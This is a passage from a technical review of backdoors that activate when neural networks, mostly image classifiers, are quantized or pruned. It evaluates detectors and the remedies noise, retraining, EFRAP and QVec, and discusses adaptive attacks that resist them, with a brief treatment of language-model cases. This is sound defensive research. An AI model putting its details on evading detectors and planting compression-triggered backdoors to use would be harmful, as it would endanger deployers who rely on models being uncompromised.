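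The other four defences had already failed in full precision, so their failure at 8 bits is not evidence about the effect of quantization. The paper attributes these failures to standard settings that were not tuned for the experiment, but the test procedure may be a more basic cause. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned images whose internal activations differ from those of clean images, and STRIP looks for images with unusually stable predictions. The published procedure gives every defence only clean images, which contain no trigger. The remaining defence, adapted from *Fine-Pruning*, looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images. The paper also gives no false-positive rates, so its results cannot show how well any of the defences separate backdoored models from clean ones.

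Neural Cleanse failed at 8 bits because the pattern it reconstructed had a size of exactly 27.9 for every CIFAR-10 class. The median absolute deviation was therefore zero, and no class stood out. *Quantization Blindspots* argues that rounding creates flat regions and jumps in the loss, which make the search end at the same poor solution for every class.

Identical sizes suggest a simpler explanation, that the search received no usable gradient from the model. Only the penalty on the pattern's size would then affect the search, and it would shrink every class's pattern by the same amount. Patterns that really made the model choose ten different classes would be unlikely to all have the same size. This would be a problem with how the detector was run, and the same problem led Tian and colleagues to leave out this test.

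The paper's 4-bit experiment supports this explanation. It rounded the weights more coarsely but stored the results as floating-point numbers and ran the model normally, so gradients were available. The pattern sizes again differed between classes, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the GTSRB model. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but 4-bit rounding had reduced that model's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. If the loss of precision caused Neural Cleanse to fail, it should have done worse at 4 bits than at 8 on GTSRB too.

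A tester can avoid the problem in the same way, by running the detector on a floating-point copy that contains the quantized weights. Neural Cleanse changes only the image, so rounded weights don't block its gradient. Only rounded activations block it, and the straight-through estimator could work around that. The emulator that Ma and colleagues built for their attack shows that such a copy can closely imitate the converted model. Building one takes skill, and the tester should confirm that its predictions match the real file's.

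*Quantization Blindspots* recommends running detectors before quantization and also checking the exact configuration that will be deployed. The paper did not test a compression-activated backdoor, so its results don't justify skipping the second check. They do give testers good reason not to trust a negative result from a quantized model until they have shown that the detector can find a known backdoor in that format.

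### Comparing the two versions

Testers can also run the same images through the released and compressed models and compare the outputs. This takes little compute and needs no shadow models. A few images containing the right trigger would be enough to expose the backdoor, but without the trigger, the few differences look like normal effects of compression.

Guessing the trigger is feasible only if it is very simple. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, there are 4,555 ways to place a white square between 3 and 8 pixels wide. A tester could try each of them on a hundred images and would find the triggers used in most of the early experiments. But a 3-by-3-pixel colour pattern has 27 values, each between 0 and 255, which allows about 10⁶⁵ different patterns at each position.

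Small changes in clean accuracy might still provide a clue. In eight of Ma and colleagues' nine backdoored models, quantization changed accuracy more than in any of their clean models. But the ninth model's accuracy hardly changed, and at least one of Hong and colleagues' clean models lost more accuracy at 8 bits than any of the nine. A tester would need similar clean models to know what change is normal, and an attacker could train the original and quantized versions to agree more closely on clean images.

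A more targeted method would search for a small pattern that changes the compressed model's prediction but not the released model's. This would resemble Neural Cleanse, except that comparison with the released model would rule out patterns that fool both versions. The defender can also calculate exactly how quantization shifts each weight. Yang and colleagues assume the defender does this, but they use the shifts to remove a backdoor rather than detect one.

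Research on language models is at a similar stage. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (August 2026) proposes looking for unusual patterns in how a model's activations change when it is quantized, but leaves the design and validation of such detectors to future work. In all of its experiments, testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the malicious behaviour if the tester had checked for what the attacker targeted.

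## What removes it?

Deployers can remove many of these backdoors without finding the trigger. Before quantizing the model, they can add random noise to its weights or retrain it. They can also use EFRAP, a method by Li and colleagues that chooses whether to round each weight up or down, or QVec, a method by Yang and colleagues that quantizes the model once to measure how its weights shift, corrects the full-precision weights and quantizes them again. EFRAP has worked against the widest range of attacks so far. All four remedies start from the full-precision model, so they don't help someone who has only the quantized model.

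### Random noise before quantization

Ma and colleagues recommend adding a small random number to every weight and then quantizing as usual. This needs no images, no training and almost no computation, so it suits their intended users, who lack the skill or hardware to retrain a model.

The noise works by pushing weights out of their rounding intervals. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in their intervals, and the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ well below the scale *s*, the share of weights that end up with a different integer is about

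0.8 · σ / s.

With the scale of 0.005 from the earlier 8-bit example, σ = 0.0001 changes about 1.6% of the integers and σ = 0.001 changes about 16%. Most change by only one, which has little effect on clean images but disturbs a backdoor that depends on particular integers.

Ma and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 models for CIFAR-10. As they increased the noise from zero, the attack success rate after quantization fell and clean accuracy hardly changed. With more noise the backdoor returned, and it faded again only at levels that also damaged accuracy. They attribute the return to the second stage of their attack, which makes small adjustments to the weights to suppress the trigger in full precision. Stronger noise cancels these adjustments, so the backdoor becomes active again in the full-precision model and remains active after quantization.

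Yang and colleagues measured the effect at three noise levels, using the attack of Hong and colleagues and a second attack, labelled "interval attack" in the table. The second comes from *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), which developed it for language models. It resembles the two-stage attack of Ma and colleagues, with retraining that keeps each weight within its rounding interval. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success rate after quantization, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

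| Noise (σ) | Interval attack, 8 bits | Interval attack, 4 bits | Hong and colleagues, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 / 97.5 | 93.8 / 97.5 | 90.2 / 98.2 | 92.7 / 97.5 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 / 7.9 | 93.5 / 93.5 | 90.7 / 98.2 | 93.1 / 97.2 |
| 0.001 | 94.0 / 6.8 | 93.4 / 31.4 | 92.2 / 65.3 | 92.9 / 96.6 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 / 43.1 | 88.4 / 67.7 | 92.2 / 25.6 | 84.7 / 97.3 |

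Noise of 0.001 almost removed the interval attack's backdoor at 8 bits and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. At 0.01 the backdoor partly returned, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The same noise was less effective at 4 bits, probably because the steps are about 16 times as wide, so far fewer weights cross a boundary.

Noise was much less effective against the attack of Hong and colleagues, which agrees with their finding that the backdoor survived noise as large as the rounding errors. This suggests that the type of attack explains the conflict with Ma and colleagues' results better than how each group added noise does. The one clear exception was ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet at 8 bits, where noise of 0.001 reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 4.9% without any loss of accuracy.

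A deployer also has no good way to choose the noise level, because measuring attack success requires the trigger and clean accuracy is a poor substitute. In the third column of results, two noise levels both gave 92.2% accuracy, but the backdoor worked on 65.3% of triggered images at one and 25.6% at the other.

### Retraining on clean images

Hong and colleagues concluded that, of the remedies they tried, only retraining was consistently effective. They fine-tuned all layers of a backdoored ResNet-18 model on a small subset of the CIFAR-10 training data and then quantized it. The attack success rate was 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about the rate expected by chance. Retraining also repaired a model they had trained to lose accuracy when quantized. The repaired model kept 93.4% accuracy at 8 bits and 85.7% at 4 bits.

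They suggest that the attack moves a model into an unstable region, where small changes to the weights have large effects, and that retraining moves it back. Retraining only the last layer didn't remove the attack's effect. When they used this method to adapt a Tiny ImageNet model, attacked so that it would lose accuracy when quantized, to CIFAR-10, the new classifier had about 74% accuracy in full precision but only 20–24% after quantization.

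Li and colleagues later found an attack that retraining did not remove. They gave the defender 5% of the data with correct labels, retrained ResNet-18 models in full precision and quantized them to 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of the attack by Tian and colleagues from 99.9% to 1.7% and that of the attack by Hong and colleagues from 99.2% to 3.1%. The success rate of the attack by Ma and colleagues only fell from 99.1% to 99.0%. The results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, where retraining also lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 6.2 points. At 4 bits on that dataset, the attack by Tian and colleagues also remained effective after retraining, with a success rate of 94.4%.

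Ma and colleagues' attack may resist retraining because its first stage pushes weights towards the middle of their rounding intervals. The released model already classifies clean images correctly, so retraining on them may move the weights too little to change many of the integers they round to. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why random noise, which moves every weight, can remove the backdoor when retraining doesn't.

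More elaborate repairs for ordinary backdoors either left the attack partly working or reduced accuracy. Neural attention distillation, which trains a model to imitate the internal activity of a retrained copy, reduced the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attack to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 39.7%. I-BAU, which searches for patterns that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them, left the success rate at 37.3%. The method from *Fine-Pruning*, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, left it at 92.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same method reduced the success rate to 0.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.6 points.

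Hong and colleagues seem too pessimistic in doubting that many users have the data and computing power to retrain a model. Their own repair used only a small subset of the training data, and fine-tuning takes much less computation than full training. A stronger reason for caution is that fine-tuning can activate a backdoor that an attacker has prepared for it, as in *Dormant Backdoor*.

### Choosing the rounding direction with EFRAP

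Reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest rounding errors disables the backdoor but can also damage accuracy. EFRAP (Error-guided Flipped Rounding with Activation Preservation) therefore decides for each weight whether the damage from reversing its rounding would be acceptable. The deployer needs the full-precision model and a set of clean, unlabelled images, which was 1% of the data in the experiments.

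For each weight *w*, EFRAP first records the direction *R* of nearest rounding (1 for up, 0 for down) and the rounding error *E*, which is the distance from *w* to its nearest permitted value. It then replaces the choice between up and down with a number *C* between 0 and 1, which training can adjust gradually. *C* starts at the fractional part of *w*/*s*, which is 0.56 in the earlier example with a weight of 0.056 and a scale of 0.1.

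Training adjusts *C* to minimize a sum of three terms. The flipping term is

L_F = Σ E · D(C, 1 − R),

where *D* is the cross-entropy. It is small when *C* points in the direction opposite to nearest rounding. Multiplying by *E* gives the most influence to the weights with the largest errors.

The preservation term protects clean accuracy:

L_A = (Wx − Q(W)x)².

Here *x* is a layer's input when the network processes a clean image, *W* is the layer's full-precision weight matrix, and *Q*(*W*) is that matrix rounded according to *C*. The term is small when rounding leaves the layer's output unchanged.

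Li and colleagues derive this from the aim of keeping the model's loss on clean images constant. When the weights shift by a small amount Δ*W*, the loss changes by approximately

g · ΔW + ½ · ΔW · H · ΔWᵀ,

where *g* is the gradient and *H* the Hessian. In a well-trained model the gradient is close to zero, so the first part drops out. The Hessian of a whole network is too large to work with. Treating each layer separately and simplifying its Hessian reduces the second part to the squared difference in the layer's output. Calculating this difference doesn't require labels, and EFRAP can process one layer at a time.

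The last term,

L_P = Σ [1 − 4(C − ½)²],

is largest at *C* = ½ and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes *C* towards a definite choice. When training ends, EFRAP rounds a weight up if its *C* is above ½ and down otherwise.

The earlier example shows why removing the backdoor need not harm the normal task. The flipping term favours rounding the 25 trigger weights down to 0. Clean images don't use these weights, so the preservation term doesn't penalize this change. If all 25 are rounded to 0, the trigger adds nothing to the target's score.

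Suppose two other weights, each 0.056, respond to the same bright patch in clean images. Together they should add 0.112 to the output. Nearest rounding raises both and adds 0.2, which is 0.088 too much. Reversing both adds 0, which is 0.112 too little. Reversing only one adds 0.1, which is 0.012 too little. The preservation term therefore favours reversing only one, which keeps the output closer to the original than nearest rounding does.

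### What the EFRAP experiments found

Li and colleagues tested EFRAP against the three early attacks on ResNet-18 models. The table shows the models' clean accuracy and the attack success rate after quantization, as percentages averaged over at least three runs.

| Dataset and attack | 8 bits, nearest rounding | 8 bits, EFRAP | 4 bits, nearest rounding | 4 bits, EFRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues | 88.6 / 99.9 | 91.5 / 1.1 | 90.3 / 99.5 | 90.9 / 2.8 |
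| CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues | 91.7 / 99.2 | 93.3 / 1.0 | 88.6 / 100 | 92.7 / 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues | 85.2 / 99.1 | 86.5 / 2.4 | 81.3 / 96.7 | 85.2 / 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Tian and colleagues | 56.3 / 99.8 | 57.0 / 0.5 | 50.4 / 98.3 | 55.3 / 2.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Hong and colleagues | 54.6 / 99.3 | 55.5 / 4.3 | 44.2 / 98.7 | 54.8 / 1.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Ma and colleagues | 55.9 / 96.8 | 58.5 / 0.9 | 47.0 / 96.4 | 57.5 / 0.6 |

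EFRAP reduced the attack success rate to 4.3% or less in all twelve cases, and accuracy rose every time. EFRAP took about seven minutes to quantize a ResNet-18 model for Tiny ImageNet on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. In 4-bit tests on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, it also cut the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack from between 88.7% and 99.9% to below 1.5%.

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the backdoor had been using some of the quantized model's limited capacity. The preservation term is a simpler explanation. Nearest rounding rounds each weight separately, whereas EFRAP can let the errors of several weights offset each other. This would probably improve a model without a backdoor too. The gains were largest at 4 bits on Tiny ImageNet, where nearest rounding does the most damage.

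The researchers tested the method with parts left out, using CIFAR-10, 4-bit quantization and Ma and colleagues' attack. The results of this ablation support the need to protect accuracy.

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (nearest rounding) | 81.3 | 96.7 |
| Flipping | 51.5 | 5.7 |
| Flipping and preservation | 84.4 | 1.7 |
| All three | 85.2 | 2.3 |

The flipping term alone removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Adding the preservation term restored the accuracy and weakened the backdoor further. The table has no row for the preservation term alone, so it doesn't show how much of the success comes from deliberately reversing large errors. Any method that chooses rounding directions to preserve clean outputs would also disturb the pattern the attacker prepared.

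EFRAP worked less consistently when Yang and colleagues tested it. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced attack success to 6.8% or less in seven of eight combinations of network, attack and bit width. The exception was MobileNetV2 at 4 bits with the interval attack, where the attack still succeeded 38.6% of the time and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 19.5%. In one test with VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time.

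### Subtracting the effect of quantization

Yang and colleagues published QVec in June 2026. They borrow the idea from task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract the difference between two models' weights to give a model an ability or take one away. QVec treats the shift caused by quantization as an unwanted task. The deployer quantizes the model once to obtain this shift, the δ = *Q*(*W*) − *W* introduced earlier, and moves the full-precision weights the opposite way:

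W′ = W − αδ.

The deployer then quantizes *W′* and uses the result. The number α sets the size of the correction.

QVec has more in common with EFRAP than its formula suggests. Suppose that rounding shifts a weight by *e* steps. The correction moves the weight away from its rounded value until the distance is (1 + α)*e* steps. If the scale stays the same, the weight now rounds the other way when

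(1 + α) · e > ½.

QVec therefore reverses the rounding of only the weights with the largest errors. In the worked example, the error *e* is 0.44 steps, so any α above about 0.14 makes the 25 trigger weights round down to 0. If errors are spread evenly between zero and half a step, a share α/(1 + α) of the weights changes direction, which is 10% for α = 0.11 and 23% for α = 0.3. Setting α = 0.11 corresponds to the simple test in which Li and colleagues reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors.

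QVec has no term that protects each layer's output, so the deployer tries several values of α and measures accuracy on a small validation set. Both the corrected full-precision model and its quantized version must keep a chosen share of their original accuracy, such as 98%. Each value requires one more quantization and accuracy check, but no retraining.

The results below are for image classifiers with the 98% requirement. Each cell gives clean accuracy before and after the repair, then the attack success rate after the repair. Attack success rates before the repair were between 90.2% and 99.7%.

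| Dataset and network | Interval attack, 8 bits | Interval attack, 4 bits | Hong and colleagues, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.3 → 93.3; 0.5 | 93.7 → 92.5; 0.7 | 90.2 → 91.5; 0.4 | 92.7 → 91.4; 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 92.9 → 90.5; 0.1 | 92.7 → 91.5; 0.9 | 88.4 → 90.6; 0.4 | 87.4 → 88.0; 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 93.6 → 91.1; 0.2 | 92.9 → 90.9; 18.2 | 86.4 → 90.3; 5.2 | 67.9 → 82.2; 14.3 |
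| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.3 → 59.1; 0.1 | no suitable α | 60.3 → 58.4; 1.5 | 58.4 → 56.8; 1.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 46.7 → 47.6; 0.2 | 32.6 → 32.4; 1.7 | 46.8 → 48.3; 1.5 | 18.6 → 36.6; 1.4 |

At 8 bits, QVec reduced attack success to 5.2% or less in every case, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. It was less reliable at 4 bits. In one case no value of α met the accuracy requirement, which leaves the deployer with the original backdoored model. Neither QVec nor EFRAP was better in every case. For MobileNetV2 at 4 bits with the interval attack, EFRAP reduced attack success further on CIFAR-10 (to 5.4%, against 18.2% for QVec), but QVec reduced it further on Tiny ImageNet (to 1.7%, against 38.6% for EFRAP).

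It is unclear how a deployer should choose among several acceptable values of α. Yang and colleagues write that QVec needs no images with the trigger, but their published procedure selects the value with the lowest attack success rate, which nobody can measure without the trigger. Their results also do not fully match that procedure. A 95% accuracy requirement allows every value that a 98% requirement allows, so under the procedure, loosening the requirement should not raise the attack success rate. Yet for MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits with the interval attack, the rate was 12.9% with the looser requirement and 1.7% with the stricter one. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) classify QVec as dependent on attack feedback. They propose a repair for language models that avoids this dependence by restoring part of each layer's full-precision output, using only harmless example texts.

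The other QVec experiments concern language models whose harmful behaviour needs no trigger. In Gemma-2B, an attack made a chosen keyword appear in 80% to 93% of the quantized model's answers, depending on the number format, and QVec reduced this to 0.07%. These results support the general idea but are little evidence of how well QVec removes a trigger from an image classifier.

### Is it enough to change the quantizer?

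In the published version of their paper, Tian and colleagues propose testing the compressed model, and they also suggest a less demanding defence. Deployers could use unusual compression methods and change them often, so that an attacker is unlikely to predict the right one. They add that this cannot give much confidence, because an attacker may guess correctly, and that new compression methods are costly to develop and may not shrink the model enough.

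Researchers disagree about how much protection changing the quantization process offers. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* claims that even minor changes can weaken or neutralize a backdoor planted in training, but Hong and colleagues found that one model could keep its backdoor under several quantization schemes.

Part of the conflict is over what "minor" means. The claim is based on an earlier defence that modifies the quantization algorithm, a description that fits EFRAP. But EFRAP takes minutes to search for rounding directions that reverse large errors, which is quite different from switching to another standard tool.

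The attacks also differ in what they were designed for. Tian and colleagues prepared their backdoor for a single converter, and it stayed dormant under PyTorch's other backend. Hong and colleagues trained theirs for several bit widths at once. Li and colleagues compared all three early attacks more directly by testing them with the same three quantizers, which aim to reduce errors. The table shows attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits.

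| Quantizer | Tian and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| OMSE | 99.8 | 94.0 | 89.7 |
| OCS | 1.2 | 99.1 | 2.4 |
| ACIQ | 1.1 | 97.9 | 99.1 |

Hong and colleagues' backdoor still worked after all three changes, which would be expected if training for several precisions makes it less dependent on exact integers. These figures also support the higher of the conflicting success rates they reported for OMSE and ACIQ. The other two backdoors worked under only some quantizers.

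The results were different on Tiny ImageNet, where OMSE reduced the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack to 23.0% and OCS reduced it to 50.8%, but Ma and colleagues' attack still had a 99.3% success rate under OMSE. At 4 bits, OCS also reduced the models' accuracy to at most 41% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the quantizer can therefore remove a backdoor by luck, but a deployer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether it has.

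Quantization is also unreliable as a remedy for ordinary backdoors, which are active from the start. Hong and colleagues trained such backdoors in VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. At 8 bits, the attack success rate stayed above 96% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. At 4 bits, it fell to 34.9% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet, but these models also lost 16 and 11 points of accuracy. For VGG-16, it remained at 88.3% and 95.9% on the same two datasets. MobileNetV2 reached 0% on Tiny ImageNet only because the model had stopped working, with 1.9% accuracy. EFRAP and QVec do not solve this problem because they were designed only for backdoors that quantization activates.

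### Attackers who know the remedy

Li and colleagues tested EFRAP against an attacker who expects reversed rounding, using the backdoor mentioned earlier that activates when every weight rounds the opposite way. With EFRAP, the backdoor succeeded 1.7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 92.2%. They think the attack failed because EFRAP reverses only selected weights. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the attacker prepared for a different rounding rule from the one the defender used. An attacker could also run EFRAP on many finished models and release one whose backdoor happened to survive.

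Yang and colleagues tested QVec against an attacker who trains a few extreme weights into each layer. These weights stretch the quantization scale, so a fixed correction affects ordinary weights more than those that carry the backdoor. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec still reduced attack success from 91.9% to 8.0%. But the attack had already lowered the quantized model's clean accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, so a deployer would probably have rejected the model. At 4 bits, attack success fell from 50.1% to 20.3%, and the repaired model had only 48.1% accuracy. An attacker who kept accuracy high would be a better test.

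Noise and retraining have a weaker record, since each has failed against an attack not designed to resist it. Hong and colleagues' backdoor survived noise in most tests, and Ma and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining.

The experiments with these four remedies all concern backdoors that quantization activates. For pruning, Tian and colleagues suggest only testing the compressed model and using unexpected methods, and they assume that the deployer doesn't retrain. EFRAP doesn't transfer directly to pruning, because pruning involves no choice between rounding up and down. The QVec formula could be applied, with δ equal to −*w* for every deleted weight and zero for the rest. The correction would then multiply the weights marked for deletion by 1 + α. Some would grow large enough to survive, perhaps including those that suppress the trigger, but the pruning tool might delete other useful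 weights in their place. Retraining the pruned model seems more promising, but the failure against Ma and colleagues' attack is a reason to test it first.
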